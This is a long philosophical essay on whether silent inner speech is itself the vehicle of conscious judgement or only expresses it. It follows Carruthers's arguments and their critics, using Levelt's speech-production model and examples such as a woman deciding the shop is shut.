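# Inner speech as the vehicle of conscious judgement, and how we know what we think

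## Judgements, inner speech and the question of what carries a thought

Inner speech is the silent talk that many people notice in their own minds, often just as they reach a conclusion. Suppose a woman sets out late one evening to buy milk. She glances at her watch, silently says "The shop will be shut by now", and turns back. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether that sentence was her conclusion. Some hold that it was. Others hold that she had already reached her conclusion in a part of her mind that does not use English, and that the sentence reported it. If someone asks why she turned back, she can answer at once, seemingly because she remembers the sentence. Whether the sentence was the conclusion or only evidence of it affects how well she knows her own mind.

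An *occurrent judgement* is the event of concluding that something is so. Hers happened at a particular moment, between the glance and the turn. A *belief* is a standing state, which a person can hold for years without thinking about it. Her long-held belief that the shop shuts at nine helped to produce the judgement. The judgement then produced a new belief, that the shop was shut, which she kept while she thought about other things on the way home.

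The *content* of a thought or sentence is what it represents as being the case. A French speaker in her position might have said silently "Le magasin sera fermé" and reached a conclusion with the same content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) borrows a comparison to explain this sense of the word: the contents of a mental state are like the contents of a newspaper article, not the contents of a bucket. A *vehicle* is the mental item that carries a content and has that thought's causes and effects. For the woman's silent sentence to be the vehicle of her judgement, the glance at the watch must have caused the sentence, and the sentence must have made her turn round. A sentence that had the right content but only accompanied these events would not be the vehicle.

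The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines inner speech in deliberately neutral terms, as a mental phenomenon that is keyed to a natural language and often available to introspection. "Keyed to" leaves open whether the episode occurs in a language such as English or only represents it, as an audio recording represents someone's speech. Some inner speech is only a fragment, such as "Shut!" When it is a whole sentence in auditory or motor imagery, so that the person seems to hear the words or to begin saying them, it is an *imaged sentence*.

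*Self-knowledge*, in this literature, means knowledge of one's own mental states, both standing ones such as beliefs and passing ones such as judgements. The woman may know that the shop is shut and also know that she has concluded so, but only the second is self-knowledge, because it is about her. She can be right that she reached this conclusion even if the shop has extended its hours and the conclusion is wrong.

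The same silent words can occur without any judgement. She might be *supposing* that the shop is shut, to see what would follow, with no view yet on whether it is. She might be *rehearsing* what to tell a flatmate when she comes home with nothing. Or she might be *remembering* a friend's remark from the previous night, perhaps in the friend's voice. She takes the sentence to be true, stops wondering and acts on it only when she is judging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sam Wilkinson holds that imagery can take part in remembering, judging and reasoning as well as in imagining. Daniel Gregory compares imagined speech to an actor's lines and inner speech proper to ordinary conversation. So neither side can equate judging with the mere occurrence of the words, and anyone who thinks that imaged sentences are sometimes judgements has to explain what distinguishes those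 from the rest.

### How speech is made, and where inner speech stops

Many arguments about inner speech rely on a model of ordinary speech that the psycholinguist Willem Levelt set out in 1989. Levelt (2001) summarises the speaker's steps in *Relations between Speech Production and Speech Perception* as conceptual preparation, grammatical encoding, phonological encoding and articulation. If the woman had spoken aloud, the steps would have run roughly as follows.

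1. She prepares a *message*, a conceptual structure with no words in it yet: that shop, the state of being closed, the present hour.
2. She selects words that fit the concepts and puts them in grammatical order. Here "shop" wins over "store" and "shut" over "closed". At this step each word has a grammatical role but no sound.
3. She retrieves the *sound form* of the words and packs the sounds into syllables, often across word boundaries. Levelt's example is "I'll send it", which comes out as "I'll-sen-dit".
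4. She plans the movements of tongue, lips and voice, and then makes them.

*Inner versus Overt Speech Production* gives approximate times for these steps. Word selection ends about 275 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, packing into syllables starts at about 355, movement planning at about 455 and articulation at about 600. Outside an experiment, no stimulus marks the start of the process, so the figures are a guide to the order and scale of the steps more than to their exact timing in spontaneous thought.

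Levelt's model also contains what he calls a perceptual loop. Speakers listen to themselves, and they can catch some slips before uttering them. To explain this, Levelt proposes that an internal version of the coming utterance goes to the same comprehension system that speakers use for other people's talk. If he is right, the woman understands her own silent sentence with the system she would use if a stranger said it to her.

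Researchers agree that inner speech stops before audible articulation but disagree about the stage at which it stops. In 1989 Levelt placed it at the end of speech planning, in the phonetic code that feeds the articulators. He changed his mind after experiments he ran with Linda Wheeldon showed that speakers could still monitor their internal speech when other material filled the short-term store that holds the phonetic code. He concluded that they were monitoring something more abstract, a string of syllables.

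In *Motor movement matters*, Oppenheim and Dell (2010) asked volunteers to recite phrases like tongue-twisters in inner speech and report the errors they "heard". Errors in overt speech produce real words more often than chance predicts, so "reef" turns into "leaf" more readily than "wreath" turns into "leath". They also tend to swap similar sounds, so "reef" becomes "leaf" more often than it becomes "beef". The first tendency belongs to the level of words and their sounds, and the second to the level of articulation. Both appeared when the volunteers silently mouthed the phrases, but only the preference for real words appeared when they kept their mouths still. Oppenheim and Dell concluded that inner speech is flexible and takes on articulatory detail when the speaker mouths the words.

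The evidence is mixed. Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues (2019), in *The ConDialInt Model*, cite another tongue-twister experiment in which silent errors did tend to involve similar sounds. *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* reports a slow brain wave, of a kind that normally precedes movement, before people silently produced a single speech sound. By contrast, a tradition dating back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky describes inner speech so condensed that it has lost its sound and most of its grammar, and is close to a bare message. Grandchamp and colleagues place these at opposite ends of one scale, and hold that inner speech can stop at different points along it depending on the occasion. That seems the most reasonable way to reconcile the results.

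If the woman's inner speech about the shop were fully condensed, it would contain no imaged sentence. She would have a definite thought without words or pictures, which psychologists call *unsymbolized thinking* and some philosophers explain as speech that stops at the message stage. A claim that imaged sentences are judgements therefore covers only the thoughts she has in imaged words.

In Levelt's model the message comes before the words, but this doesn't show that she had reached her conclusion before any words came. A speaker also needs a message to ask whether the shop is shut, or to suppose that it is, so having a message with the right content doesn't mean she has reached a conclusion. José Luis Bermúdez adds that a speaker can sharpen a thought while putting it into words, though he still holds that the finished sentence expresses a thought that exists by then.

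### The rival views

On the *vehicle view*, some conscious judgements consist in imaged sentences. The woman's silent "The shop will be shut by now" was itself her judgement that it would be, and it made her turn round. On the *expression view*, an imaged sentence expresses a separate judgement, and the woman's judgement caused both the sentence and her turning round. In *Conscious Thinking*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (1998) distinguished inner speech that is "constitutive of thinking" from inner speech that is "merely expressive of it". He preferred the vehicle view at the time, arguing that the expression view leaves no conscious propositional thinking, but has since adopted the expression view.

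Langland-Hassan and Vicente (2018) observe in *Inner Speech* that ordinary ideas about speech and thought make inner speech seem both an expression of thought and thought itself. People seem to assert, ask and command in inner speech just as they do aloud, and most theorists hold that utterances aloud express thoughts, so silent utterances should express thoughts too. But inner speech also resembles thought as people ordinarily understand it, because it is private and they can choose whether to voice it.

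The expression view is often paired with a theory of what thoughts are made of. Jerry Fodor proposed in 1975 that people think in an inner code, often called *Mentalese*, which has its own grammar and is not a natural language such as English. If all thinking happens in Mentalese, an English sentence in the head can at most express a thought. Levelt's account of the message suggests a similar conclusion without an inner language, because it treats the message as conceptual in structure, not linguistic. A defender of the expression view need not accept either theory, only that the judgement and the sentence are distinct.

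Vehicle views differ in scope. In *Talking to Ourselves*, Munroe argues that language is the necessary medium for certain abstract concepts. His main example is whole numbers. He argues that without number words, or some other code for generating numbers, people could not think about exact large quantities. Munroe does not extend the claim to all conceptual thought, but Christopher Gauker does. Gauker holds that people think in natural language, but he separates inner speech from the auditory imagery through which they become aware of it. On his view, the silent English sentence is a soundless event in the brain, and the image that the woman "hears" only represents it.

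On a weaker view, inner speech aids thought without being thought. The woman could repeat "nine o'clock" to herself to keep the closing time in mind while she worked out how long the walk would take. Vicente and Martinez Manrique, in *Inner Speech* (2011), list broader roles of this kind, including controlling behaviour and broadcasting information across the mind. They also point out that putting things into words can do harm. In a classic experiment, people who described a face they had seen on video were then worse at picking it out than people who had read an unrelated text.

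An aid can even be indispensable. Munroe, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, considers someone doing mental arithmetic who silently repeats "six" until it is time to carry the six. On his account, the short-term store holds only the sound, so the person has to interpret the word again before using the number. The sum could not continue without the inner speech, but it does not follow that the repeated sound is a thought about six. Likewise, even if the woman could never have reached her conclusion without the sentence, the sentence might have been only a tool for reaching it.

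The positions are compatible as long as they concern different episodes. One silent sentence may help the woman remember the closing time while another expresses her annoyance. The positions conflict over whether a particular sentence, at a particular moment, was the judgement.

### Where the views come from

The idea that thinking is silent talk is ancient. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes the soul as asking itself questions and answering them, affirming and denying, and he calls opinion "a word spoken" silently to oneself. Read literally, this is close to the view that inner speech is the vehicle of judgement.

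In 1934, Vygotsky proposed that children first talk with their caregivers, then talk aloud to themselves while they work on a problem, and finally talk to themselves silently. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, contrast this with the theory of the behaviourist John B. Watson, for whom self-directed speech just gets quieter until it becomes silent thought. Vygotsky thought that speech changes as it becomes internal, with its grammar shrinking and single words taking on many private associations. His account explains why inner speech should be useful for guiding oneself, but it leaves open whether a given silent sentence is a judgement or a product of one.

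The idea that matters most for self-knowledge comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in 1949 that people often find out what they are thinking by overhearing their own silent monologues. Several current theorists have developed this suggestion. Ryle also held that thinking can consist in saying things tentatively to oneself, so on his view a person who overhears a monologue may be hearing the thinking itself rather than traces of a hidden process. Fodor's generation assumed there was such a process. As the computer became a model of the mind, most philosophers came to treat natural language as a means of communicating thoughts, and inner speech became a serious candidate for thought again only in the 1990s.

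### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can show what it would take for a sentence to be a judgement, and whether a theory is consistent with its own account of consciousness, but not how often people have sentences in mind when they conclude something.

Two kinds of self-report bear on that question of frequency. Questionnaires ask people about their inner speech in general. In experience sampling, a beeper sounds at random and people describe what they were experiencing just before it. According to Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, the two methods sometimes give contradictory results, and critics worry that the long interviews in some sampling studies shape the experiences people go on to report. Self-report also has a deeper limit. If the beeper had gone off as the woman turned, she could have reported the sentence, but she could not have told by introspection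 what form her underlying thought took or whether the sentence made her turn.

Experiments can test for causes by blocking inner speech. In *articulatory suppression*, people repeat something aloud, such as the days of the week, while they do another task. Careful experimenters add a comparison condition, such as tapping out a spatial pattern, to separate the effect of losing inner speech from the general difficulty of doing two things at once. If the woman could still work out that the shop was shut while reciting the days of the week, she did not need the sentence to do so, though a defender of the vehicle view could reply that what remained was an unconscious judgement. If she could not, the sentence may have been the judgement or only an aid to it. Brain and muscle recordings have a different weakness. Vicente and Martinez Manrique point out that it is hard to separate the signs of inner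 speech from those of language processing in general, much of which is unconscious.

Experimenters can intervene on artificial systems in ways that no one can on a person. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that researchers have already built forms of inner dialogue into language models. Many such models produce a *reasoning trace*, which is text that comes before the final answer. An experimenter can delete or alter one sentence of a trace, run the model again from that point and see whether the answer changes. The result shows what that sentence contributed in that model. Applying it to the woman with the watch would require separate evidence that her silent sentences affect what she does next in a similar way.

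## The argument that conscious judgements are imaged sentences

Carruthers (1996) defended the vehicle view at length in *Language, Thought and Consciousness*. He invited readers to reconsider a neglected idea and did not claim to have proved it. He argued that it explained the evidence better than its rivals, and accepted that new evidence or a better explanation could overturn it.

Carruthers limited his claim in two ways. He held that humans need language for some of their thinking because of how their minds happen to be built, so a creature with a different kind of mind might not need it. He also restricted the claim to conscious thoughts that are *propositional*, roughly those a person can report with a "that" clause, such as the thought that the shop is shut. Someone working out how to fit awkward boxes into a car may think in pictures, and Carruthers accepted that this is conscious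 thinking. But he doubted that any picture could be the thought that ripe apples can be either red or green. Even a picture of a cat on a mat contains more than the sentence "A cat is on a mat", since the pictured cat has to be sitting or lying in some particular way.

### The 1996 case from introspection

The book's final chapter, *The involvement of language in conscious thinking*, starts from the fact that people notice a great deal of inner speech while they think. Most of them assume that they are thinking in those words. Carruthers held that a reasonable inquirer keeps the beliefs she already has until she finds a reason to give them up. He therefore thought we should accept the vehicle view even if the case for it was only as strong as the case for its competitors.

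He considered two competitors, both of which say that thinking happens in Mentalese. One is that people translate their thoughts into English in order to remember them. People recall a list better if they link each item to something else, for example by imagining the items in different rooms of their house, and linking a Mentalese thought to an English sentence might help in the same way. The other is that people translate their thoughts because they have no other way to find out what they are thinking.

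Carruthers objected that inner speech also accompanies daydreams and trivial thoughts, which nobody needs to remember or examine, so it is unclear why anyone would make the effort to translate them into sentences. The vehicle view explains this, because a system that works by manipulating sentences will keep doing so even when this serves no purpose. He compared it to a carburettor, which keeps mixing fuel and air while the car is out of gear.

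I don't think this objection is strong, because the comparison supports the other side equally well. A habit of translating that helps with difficult thoughts could also continue during easy ones. Carruthers relied more on a different argument, which he sketched in the same chapter and set out in full two years later.

### Seven steps to a choice

The 1998 version has seven steps, which in plain words are these.

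1. A thought is conscious only if the thinker knows of it directly, without interpreting anything, and so knows of it in a different way from how she knows other people's thoughts.
2. An occurrent propositional thought either appears in inner speech or does not. If it does, the inner speech is either part of the thought or separate from it.
3. If the inner speech is separate, the thinker has to interpret it to learn what she thought, much as she would interpret someone else's remark. By step 1, the thought is not conscious.
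4. If the thought does not appear in inner speech at all, she can learn of it only by interpreting herself in some other way. By step 1, that thought is not conscious either.
5. So if people have any conscious propositional thoughts, sentences of natural language are part of those thoughts.
6. People do sometimes have conscious propositional thoughts.
7. So natural language is part of conscious thought.

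The argument is valid, and step 2 only lists the possibilities. If Carruthers is right about conscious access, expressed thoughts and wordless thoughts, then anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 6 and say that nobody ever has a conscious propositional thought. Philosophers call this kind of position *eliminativism*. On this view people still have propositional thoughts, but all of them are unconscious.

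Carruthers thought that option deserved a hearing, although it may seem absurd, because the usual defences of ordinary beliefs about the mind do not help here. Philosophers often defend the existence of beliefs and desires by pointing out that no one can explain or predict what people do without them, but unconscious beliefs and desires would explain behaviour just as well. People's impression that they notice their conscious thoughts does not settle the matter either, since fast, unnoticed interpretation would give them the same impression. The philosopher Tyler Burge had argued that critical reasoners must have direct knowledge of their own thoughts. Carruthers replied that this helps only if there is some independent reason to believe that people are critical reasoners in Burge's demanding sense.

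Carruthers still found it more reasonable to accept that language is part of conscious thought. When he reprinted the article in 2005, he described it as posing a dilemma and left the final choice to the reader. He later came close to accepting the other option, holding that there are hardly any kinds of conscious propositional attitude (Carruthers 2011). Many people find it natural to think both that they have conscious propositional thoughts and that their inner speech merely expresses them. The argument can survive his change of mind because it targets that combination of views.

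### Why he required direct access

The argument depends largely on what counts as interpretation. Carruthers gave a definition in 2009, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes in its review of his later book *The Opacity of Mind*. By this definition, a process is interpretive if it uses information about the person's circumstances, behaviour or other recent mental life, the kind of information anyone needs to work out what somebody else is thinking. Knowledge of one's own mind can therefore depend on a lot of unconscious processing without being interpretive. For example, seeing a tomato takes a lot of computation in the visual system, but the viewer does not have to consult her beliefs about the situation to know that she seems to see something red.

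Carruthers gave two main reasons for saying that conscious thoughts need direct access in this sense. The first is authority. If a woman sincerely says that she has just concluded that the shop is shut, other people normally have sufficient reason to believe her. It is hard to see why they would if she were only interpreting herself, since she would have more evidence than they do but no special authority in judging it. The second reason comes from his theory of consciousness, on which a mental state is conscious when it is directly available for its owner to think about. For example, he held that consciously thinking a jealous thought is very different from noticing how one has been behaving and inferring that one is jealous.

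The example is persuasive, but it only compares a thought that comes to mind at once with a conclusion that someone reaches by studying her own conduct. A defender of the expression view is thinking of a third case, in which the interpretation is so quick that the thinker never notices it. Ordinary ideas about consciousness do not clearly rule out counting the resulting thought as conscious. If a thought comes to her immediately and she can report it correctly, many people would call it conscious, whatever unconscious processing led to it. Carruthers recognised that some readers would reject his requirement, and suggested that they read the rest of the article as showing what would follow if it were true.

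### The bank example

Suppose a man is hurrying through town when the sentence "I just have time to get to the bank" runs through his head. "Bank" could mean a place that keeps money or the side of a river. On the expression view, a separate thought caused the sentence, and he learns what that thought was by understanding the sentence, which requires working out which kind of bank it concerns. He may work this out from his recent thoughts and current plans, or from knowing that there is no river nearby. These are facts about his circumstances and recent mental life, so on Carruthers's account his access to the thought is interpretive.

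It doesn't feel like that to the man, because the sentence seems to arrive with its meaning already in it. But most sentences he hears from other people seem to arrive that way too, and no one concludes that he has direct access to their thoughts. He may sometimes have to puzzle over what a stranger meant, or may mishear a word, but Carruthers regarded these as differences in how much can go wrong, not as evidence of two kinds of access.

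One could reply that the man needn't work out which bank he meant, because he knows what he intended to say. Carruthers answered that this assumes the man has direct access to an intention he has not put into words. That would already be direct access to wordless thought, which is a separate matter covered in step 4.

A more interesting reply is that the sentence might get its meaning from the thought that produced it. That thought was about money, so perhaps the sentence is too, and the man has nothing to work out. Carruthers agreed that the sentence may get its meaning this way, but argued that the part of the mind that uses the sentence still has to find out what it means, and the sentence's origin alone does not make that possible. When the man speaks aloud, a thought about money also causes his words, but that alone does not enable a listener to understand them. Carruthers added that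 if the part that uses the sentence already had access to the thought behind it, it would not need the sentence to gain that access.

In *Conscious experience versus conscious thought*, Carruthers later strengthened this answer with Levelt's perceptual loop, through which speakers check their words before saying them. The check is useful only if the comprehension system does not already have the intended message, because otherwise it would find that meaning in the words whether or not they conveyed it. If inner speech uses the same loop, the link between the sentence and the thought that produced it is probably lost before the sentence is interpreted.

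This is good support for the claim that people interpret their inner speech, but it is less clear that they have no other way of knowing what they think. Inner speech might exist because it helps with memory or rehearsal, in which case the mind could have direct access to a thought and still put it into words. Carruthers therefore needs his separate argument against direct access to wordless thought, which rests on experiments in which people confidently gave false explanations of their own choices.

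Carruthers allowed that such access was possible. A mind could contain a mechanism that responded to a Mentalese judgement by placing the same Mentalese sentence inside a longer one, meaning "I have just thought that...". The thinker would then know what she had thought without noticing a sentence of any kind. Carruthers argued that human minds probably lack this mechanism. People sometimes interpret themselves without realising it, and he thought it simpler to suppose that they always do so with wordless thoughts than that they have two routes to knowing those thoughts which feel exactly the same. That preference is reasonable, but the step from "sometimes" to "always" is the easiest part of the argument to dispute.

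### Interpretation before and after the thought

The word "bank" is ambiguous whichever view is right, so the man's mind has to interpret the sentence even if the sentence is his thought. A defender of the vehicle view has to explain why that doesn't make his access interpretive on both views.

Carruthers replied that what matters is whether the interpretation comes before or after the event that produces the thought's effects. On the expression view, the man first has a thought about the place where he keeps his money. The thought makes him walk faster. It also produces a sentence, which he then interprets, and so learns what he was thinking. The thought would have had these effects even if he had never understood the sentence.

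On the vehicle view, the language system settles the meaning of "bank" while producing the image he becomes aware of. The interpreted sentence then makes him walk faster. He doesn't have to interpret his thought to find out what it was, because the conscious thought didn't exist until the interpretation was complete. Carruthers compared this to visual imagery. On the leading model at the time, the brain creates a visual image by sending an input to the visual system, which processes it as it would a real scene. The person is aware of the image that results from this processing, so she doesn't have to interpret it again.

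In his later paper, Carruthers considers a case in which a Mentalese thought with one content sets off the sentence, but the language system gives the sentence a different content. He says that the conscious thought has the content the language system supplied, provided that this content is the one that goes on to have a thought's effects. If an unconscious thought about the river led to a sentence that the man understood as being about money, he consciously thought about money, and he is right when he reports it. On the expression view, he would have misunderstood himself. The vehicle view makes his report secure partly by changing which event the report has to match.

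### A test for a vehicle

None of this shows that imaged sentences function as thoughts. Carruthers saw that a sentence could be a necessary step towards an action without functioning as a thought. If people learn of their Mentalese thoughts only through inner speech, then any reasoning that requires them to know what they have just thought will also require a sentence, even though the sentence only gives them access to the thought.

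He therefore proposed a stricter test. An imaged sentence is the vehicle of a thought if it has the causes and effects distinctive of that thought, and has those effects without first causing another event with the same or nearly the same content.

In his example, a person silently says "The world is getting warmer, so I must use less fuel" and then decides to walk to work instead of driving. This could happen in at least three ways.

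- A Mentalese judgement that the world is getting warmer causes the decision and also causes the sentence. The sentence has no effect on the decision, so it fails the test.
- The sentence causes a Mentalese event that means the world is getting warmer, and that event causes the decision. The sentence made a difference, but it still fails, because the Mentalese event did the thought's work.
- The interpreted sentence combines with the person's other beliefs and desires, such as the belief that driving uses fuel, and causes the decision with no Mentalese copy in between. Here the sentence passes.

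In *The involvement of language in conscious thinking*, Carruthers had committed himself to a weaker condition, that the person would not have drawn the same conscious conclusions or acted as she did if she had never formed the sentence. This condition would also hold if the sentence worked only by producing a Mentalese copy.

### Three ways a sentence could pass

Carruthers described three kinds of mind in which the test could be met. In one, unconscious thinking uses Mentalese, but some of the resulting thoughts also produce imaged sentences, and a separate reasoning system works on those sentences directly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested that people can learn to make some inferences that are possible only when their thoughts are in words. If so, the person in the example might have an unconscious thought about the warming world and then a conscious one with the same content,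 but only the conscious thought, which is in English, could lead her to the conclusion about fuel.

Another possibility is that unconscious thinking also uses natural language, but without the sounds. Carruthers borrowed the linguist Noam Chomsky's notion of *logical form*, a level at which a sentence has words and an unambiguous grammatical structure but no pronunciation. A person could think unconsciously with the soundless version of a sentence and consciously with the imaged one. In the book, Carruthers argued that this was simpler than supposing that people store all their concepts twice, once in English and once in Mentalese.

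The last proposal came from Keith Frankish, who developed an earlier idea of Dennett's. The sentence about the warming world comes to mind, and the person decides to accept it, which means adopting a policy of using it as a premise when she reasons about what to believe and do. If she keeps to the policy, the sentence will have many of the effects of a belief. The whole person gives the sentence its role by making a decision, whereas in the other two proposals an automatic system does so.

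These proposals also bear on the objection that the real thought is the message in Levelt's model, not the sentence. Carruthers could grant that the message is a Mentalese thought but say it remains unconscious, while the sentence functions as the conscious thought. Or he could say that the message is already in natural language, at the level of logical form. He was also tempted to reject Levelt's model altogether. If every sentence needs an earlier representation of its content, then a Mentalese sentence should need one too, and so on without end. Since the series has to stop somewhere, it might stop at the English sentence.

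All three are coherent, but they show only how a mind could meet the test, not that human minds do. Carruthers acknowledged that anyone who accepts his preferred conclusion is committed to one of the three. Another difficulty concerns what interpretation adds to a sentence. In the later paper, Carruthers represents an understood sentence as a pair: the English words and a Mentalese sentence that gives their meaning. He says that whether the thought is a judgement or a supposition depends on what the Mentalese sentence goes on to do.

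On that account the English words seem at risk of failing his own test, since a Mentalese item with the same content now has the effects. He says only that the words are *partly* constitutive of the thought, for example because the mind could not have formed or accepted that Mentalese sentence without them. But this is close to calling the words an indispensable tool. The version in which a reasoning system works directly on English sentences avoids the problem only if understanding a sentence does not consist in attaching a Mentalese translation to it.

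### From the sentence to the report

The vehicle view also includes an account of how people know what they have just thought. The account combines a point about memory from the 1996 book with one about grammar from the 1998 article.

1. The person silently says "The world is getting warmer", and she is aware of the sentence as something she already understands.
2. Short-term memory keeps a record of the sentence for a few moments, so she can recall the words she used.
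3. She can tell that the sentence means something to her. Nothing about it feels unfamiliar, and she is confident that she would know how to go on from it.
4. She places the sentence inside a longer one: "I have just thought that the world is getting warmer."
5. She can now think about the thought itself, and might add "That thought may have been too hasty."

The fourth step solves a problem about how a person knows the content of her thought. On some theories, what a sentence means to her depends partly on the inferences she is disposed to draw from it, and she can't survey all of those in the moment after a thought. Carruthers answers that she doesn't need to survey them to know straight away what she was thinking. Whatever "warmer" meant in the original sentence, it means the same in her report, so she can report the content by reusing the words, without identifying it separately.

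The third step matters because a person can recall words that mean nothing to her. Carruthers mentions someone who has heard a lot of French but learned little of it, and who can repeat French sentences in her head. If she put one of them after "I have just thought that", she would not be reporting a thought.

This mechanism is attractively simple and would make mistakes about content rare, but it does not by itself favour the vehicle view. Someone who holds the expression view can say that the person recalls and repeats her sentence in the same way, and that her report is accurate whenever the sentence matches the judgement behind it. Carruthers replies that the match will often be imperfect. "The door is open" does not specify which door, or whether it is unlocked or wide open, whereas the underlying Mentalese thought would have to. Repeating the English sentence would leave out that detail.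 So the expression view can explain why such reports are usually good enough, but not why they should be direct.

Another gap is that the mechanism lets a person know *what* she thought, but not whether she *judged* it to be true or merely supposed it. Carruthers held in 1996 that an imaged sentence is a judgement because of its typical causes and effects. For instance, it tends to answer a question and to leave a lasting belief. He doubted that people could always detect these causes and effects by introspection, and conceded that they must sometimes interpret themselves to know whether they were judging. By the first step of his own argument, a judgement that someone knows about only by interpretation is not conscious *as a judgement*, even if she has direct access to its content.

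### What noticing the words can show

The 1996 case began with what people notice when they think, and the philosopher Edouard Machery challenged that starting point in 2005. He distinguished an image's content, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is the format it has in the brain. When a woman hears "The shop will be shut by now" in her head, she has an auditory or motor image that represents those English words. She does not learn from this what format the image has in her brain, let alone what format her thought has. A person can picture a printed page without having anything printed in her head. In the same way, Machery argued, noticing English words in an image does not show that one is thinking in English.

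The objection seems right, and it seriously weakens the earlier argument. Carruthers initially favoured the vehicle view because people already believe that they think in words. If they believe this only because they notice the words, and noticing the words is no guide to the format of thought, that initial preference is hard to justify. The objection also applies to Carruthers's remark that nobody has any idea what a sentence of Mentalese would be like. If introspection never reveals the format of a thought, this would be true even if people consciously thought in Mentalese, so it is no evidence that they do not.

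The seven-step argument is less vulnerable, because it uses introspection mainly to establish that inner speech exists, which Machery does not dispute. Carruthers warned in 1998 that the experience of hearing meaning in silent words could not establish his conclusion, since the words would also need to have the causal role of a thought. In the later paper he claims even less for introspection, writing that it can show at most that people are sometimes aware of their own thoughts without making any *conscious* inference. An unconscious inference could still lie behind every such case. If it does, the belief that people have conscious propositional thoughts, on which the sixth step depends, is in doubt.

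## Whether a sentence can do the work of a judgement

A judgement ends inquiry and then guides inference and action. Once the woman had concluded that the shop was shut, she could infer that there would be no milk for breakfast and turn back. By Carruthers's test, her imaged sentence is the vehicle of that judgement only if the sentence itself has these effects.

Two cases can test any account of how a sentence in inner speech might serve as a judgement. A nervous airline passenger silently repeats "This plane is perfectly safe" without believing it, so an account on which her sentence is a judgement is too broad. A man sees that his watch disagrees with the station clock and silently says "My watch is ten minutes slow", but for the rest of the week he reads the time from it as before. His case is less clear. He may have made the judgement and lost track of it, or never made it, and a good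 account should explain what the difference would be.

### Conscious thinking without conscious judging

In *Conscious experience versus conscious thought*, Carruthers argues that the vehicle view, if true, would not establish everything people ordinarily believe about their thoughts. He imagines that a Mentalese sentence carries a tag that marks it as a belief or a desire and makes other mental systems treat it accordingly, for example by drawing inferences from it. English sentences have no such tag, so "The door is open" can state a belief, ask a question, tell someone to shut the door or introduce a supposition.

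Carruthers argues that tone of voice does not give a person direct access to her judgements, even if a judgement in inner speech sounds like an assertion. The tone can be flat, and even a marked tone needs interpreting. If someone says "The door is open" sharply, a listener may need to know who has authority over whom to tell whether the speaker is complaining or giving an order. Carruthers concludes that a person has direct access only to the content of her thought, so there may be conscious thinking but no conscious judging.

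This is a conclusion about self-knowledge. The sentence could have all the effects of a judgement even if she had to interpret herself to know that it did. In the same paper, Carruthers allows that saying a sentence silently might lead someone to accept its content for the first time, for instance through the kind of policy Frankish describes. He needed a different argument to show that the sentence could not be the judgement.

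### "I'll do it now"

That argument concerns what it takes to settle a question. Vierkant's *How Do You Know That You Settled a Question?* discusses a version that Carruthers published in 2007. Philosophers commonly assume that people acquire an intention by settling the question of what to do. Carruthers used this assumption to argue that no one ever acquires an intention consciously, even when she asserts it in inner speech. On Oxford University Press's blog, he holds that when a person silently says "I'll do it now", her access to her decision is as indirect as her access to someone else's when they say the same words aloud, even though she seems to hear herself deciding.

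If she had already decided, the sentence only expresses her decision. If she had not, Carruthers thinks the sentence causes the action indirectly. She interprets the sentence as a decision and so comes to believe that she has decided. She also wants to carry out her decisions, and this belief and desire, both unconscious, lead her to act. On this account the sentence is an early cause of the action, but something later settles what she will do.

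Carruthers's account of judgement has the same structure, but interpretation plays a larger role than the desire to keep one's word. Peters (2014), in *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes*, illustrates it with someone who has been wondering about the weather and silently says "It will rain today". A judgement would end her reasoning on the matter and be directly available to guide action. Carruthers denies that the sentence does either, because she could say it without believing it. He holds that whether it then works like a belief or a supposition depends on how she interprets it.

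The example of the nervous passenger shows that saying a sentence silently is not enough for a judgement, but some silent sentences could still be judgements. To rule this out, Carruthers needs the stronger claim that some further reasoning always comes between the sentence and its effects. That is an empirical claim, and the possibility of insincere inner speech does not establish it.

Carruthers also came to think that the states which do settle questions are never conscious. *On central cognition* (2014) reviews research on working memory, the system that keeps information in mind for use, and argues that it depends on sensory images and has no place where goals, decisions or non-sensory judgements can be active. In *The Centered Mind* (2015), he allows that abstract concepts can be bound into an image, so that people experience themselves as judging or deciding, but says that their actual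 beliefs and decisions remain unconscious. By the time of *The Illusion of Conscious Thought* (2017), he held that episodes of thought are always unconscious. He had rejected the vehicle view because he thought that the sentences we consciously image do not settle questions, and that the judgements which do so are unconscious.

The second half of that position relies on studies of attention, in which the brain directs attentional signals to its sensory areas. Krempel (2023), in *Aphantasia, Unsymbolized Thinking and Conscious Thought*, points out that those studies used perceptual tasks, so activity in sensory areas is to be expected. They reveal little about whether people can attend to an abstract thought. The criticism seems fair, but it does not directly support the vehicle view, because a conscious judgement without imagery would not be an imaged sentence.

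### Whether interpretation rules out conscious judgement

Carruthers argued that if people know their own attitudes only by interpreting themselves, then no attitudes are conscious on either of the two most common approaches to consciousness. Peters accepts for the sake of argument that people know their attitudes only in this way, but denies that it follows that no attitudes are conscious.

On one approach, a mental state is conscious when its owner is aware of it. Carruthers adds that this awareness must not rest on interpretation. David Rosenthal, who defends a theory of this kind, rules out only *conscious* interpretation. Carruthers objects that a person could then have a conscious pain merely because she had unconsciously inferred from her own behaviour that she was in pain, which he finds very hard to accept. Peters has a reply that does not depend on Rosenthal's theory. To know that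 she is judging, a person has to classify her state as a judgement, but to be aware of the state she may need only a thought like "I am in *that*", which picks it out without classifying it. Such a thought might not require interpretation, even if classifying a state always does.

On the other approach, *global workspace theory*, a state is conscious when it is widely available to the mind's systems for reasoning, planning and speech. Carruthers argues that if judgements were available in this way, they would also reach the system people use to understand minds, and people would know their own judgements directly. Peters answers that this system may not take in everything that is widely available. By Carruthers's own account, it evolved to work out what people are thinking from evidence such as behaviour, so it may use only that kind of input.

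Both replies defeat the claim that interpretive self-knowledge *entails* that there are no conscious attitudes. But they do this by describing ways a mind could work, so Carruthers can still ask for evidence that human minds work in those ways. For instance, he sees no independent reason to think that people have a separate mechanism for being aware of their attitudes without classifying them.

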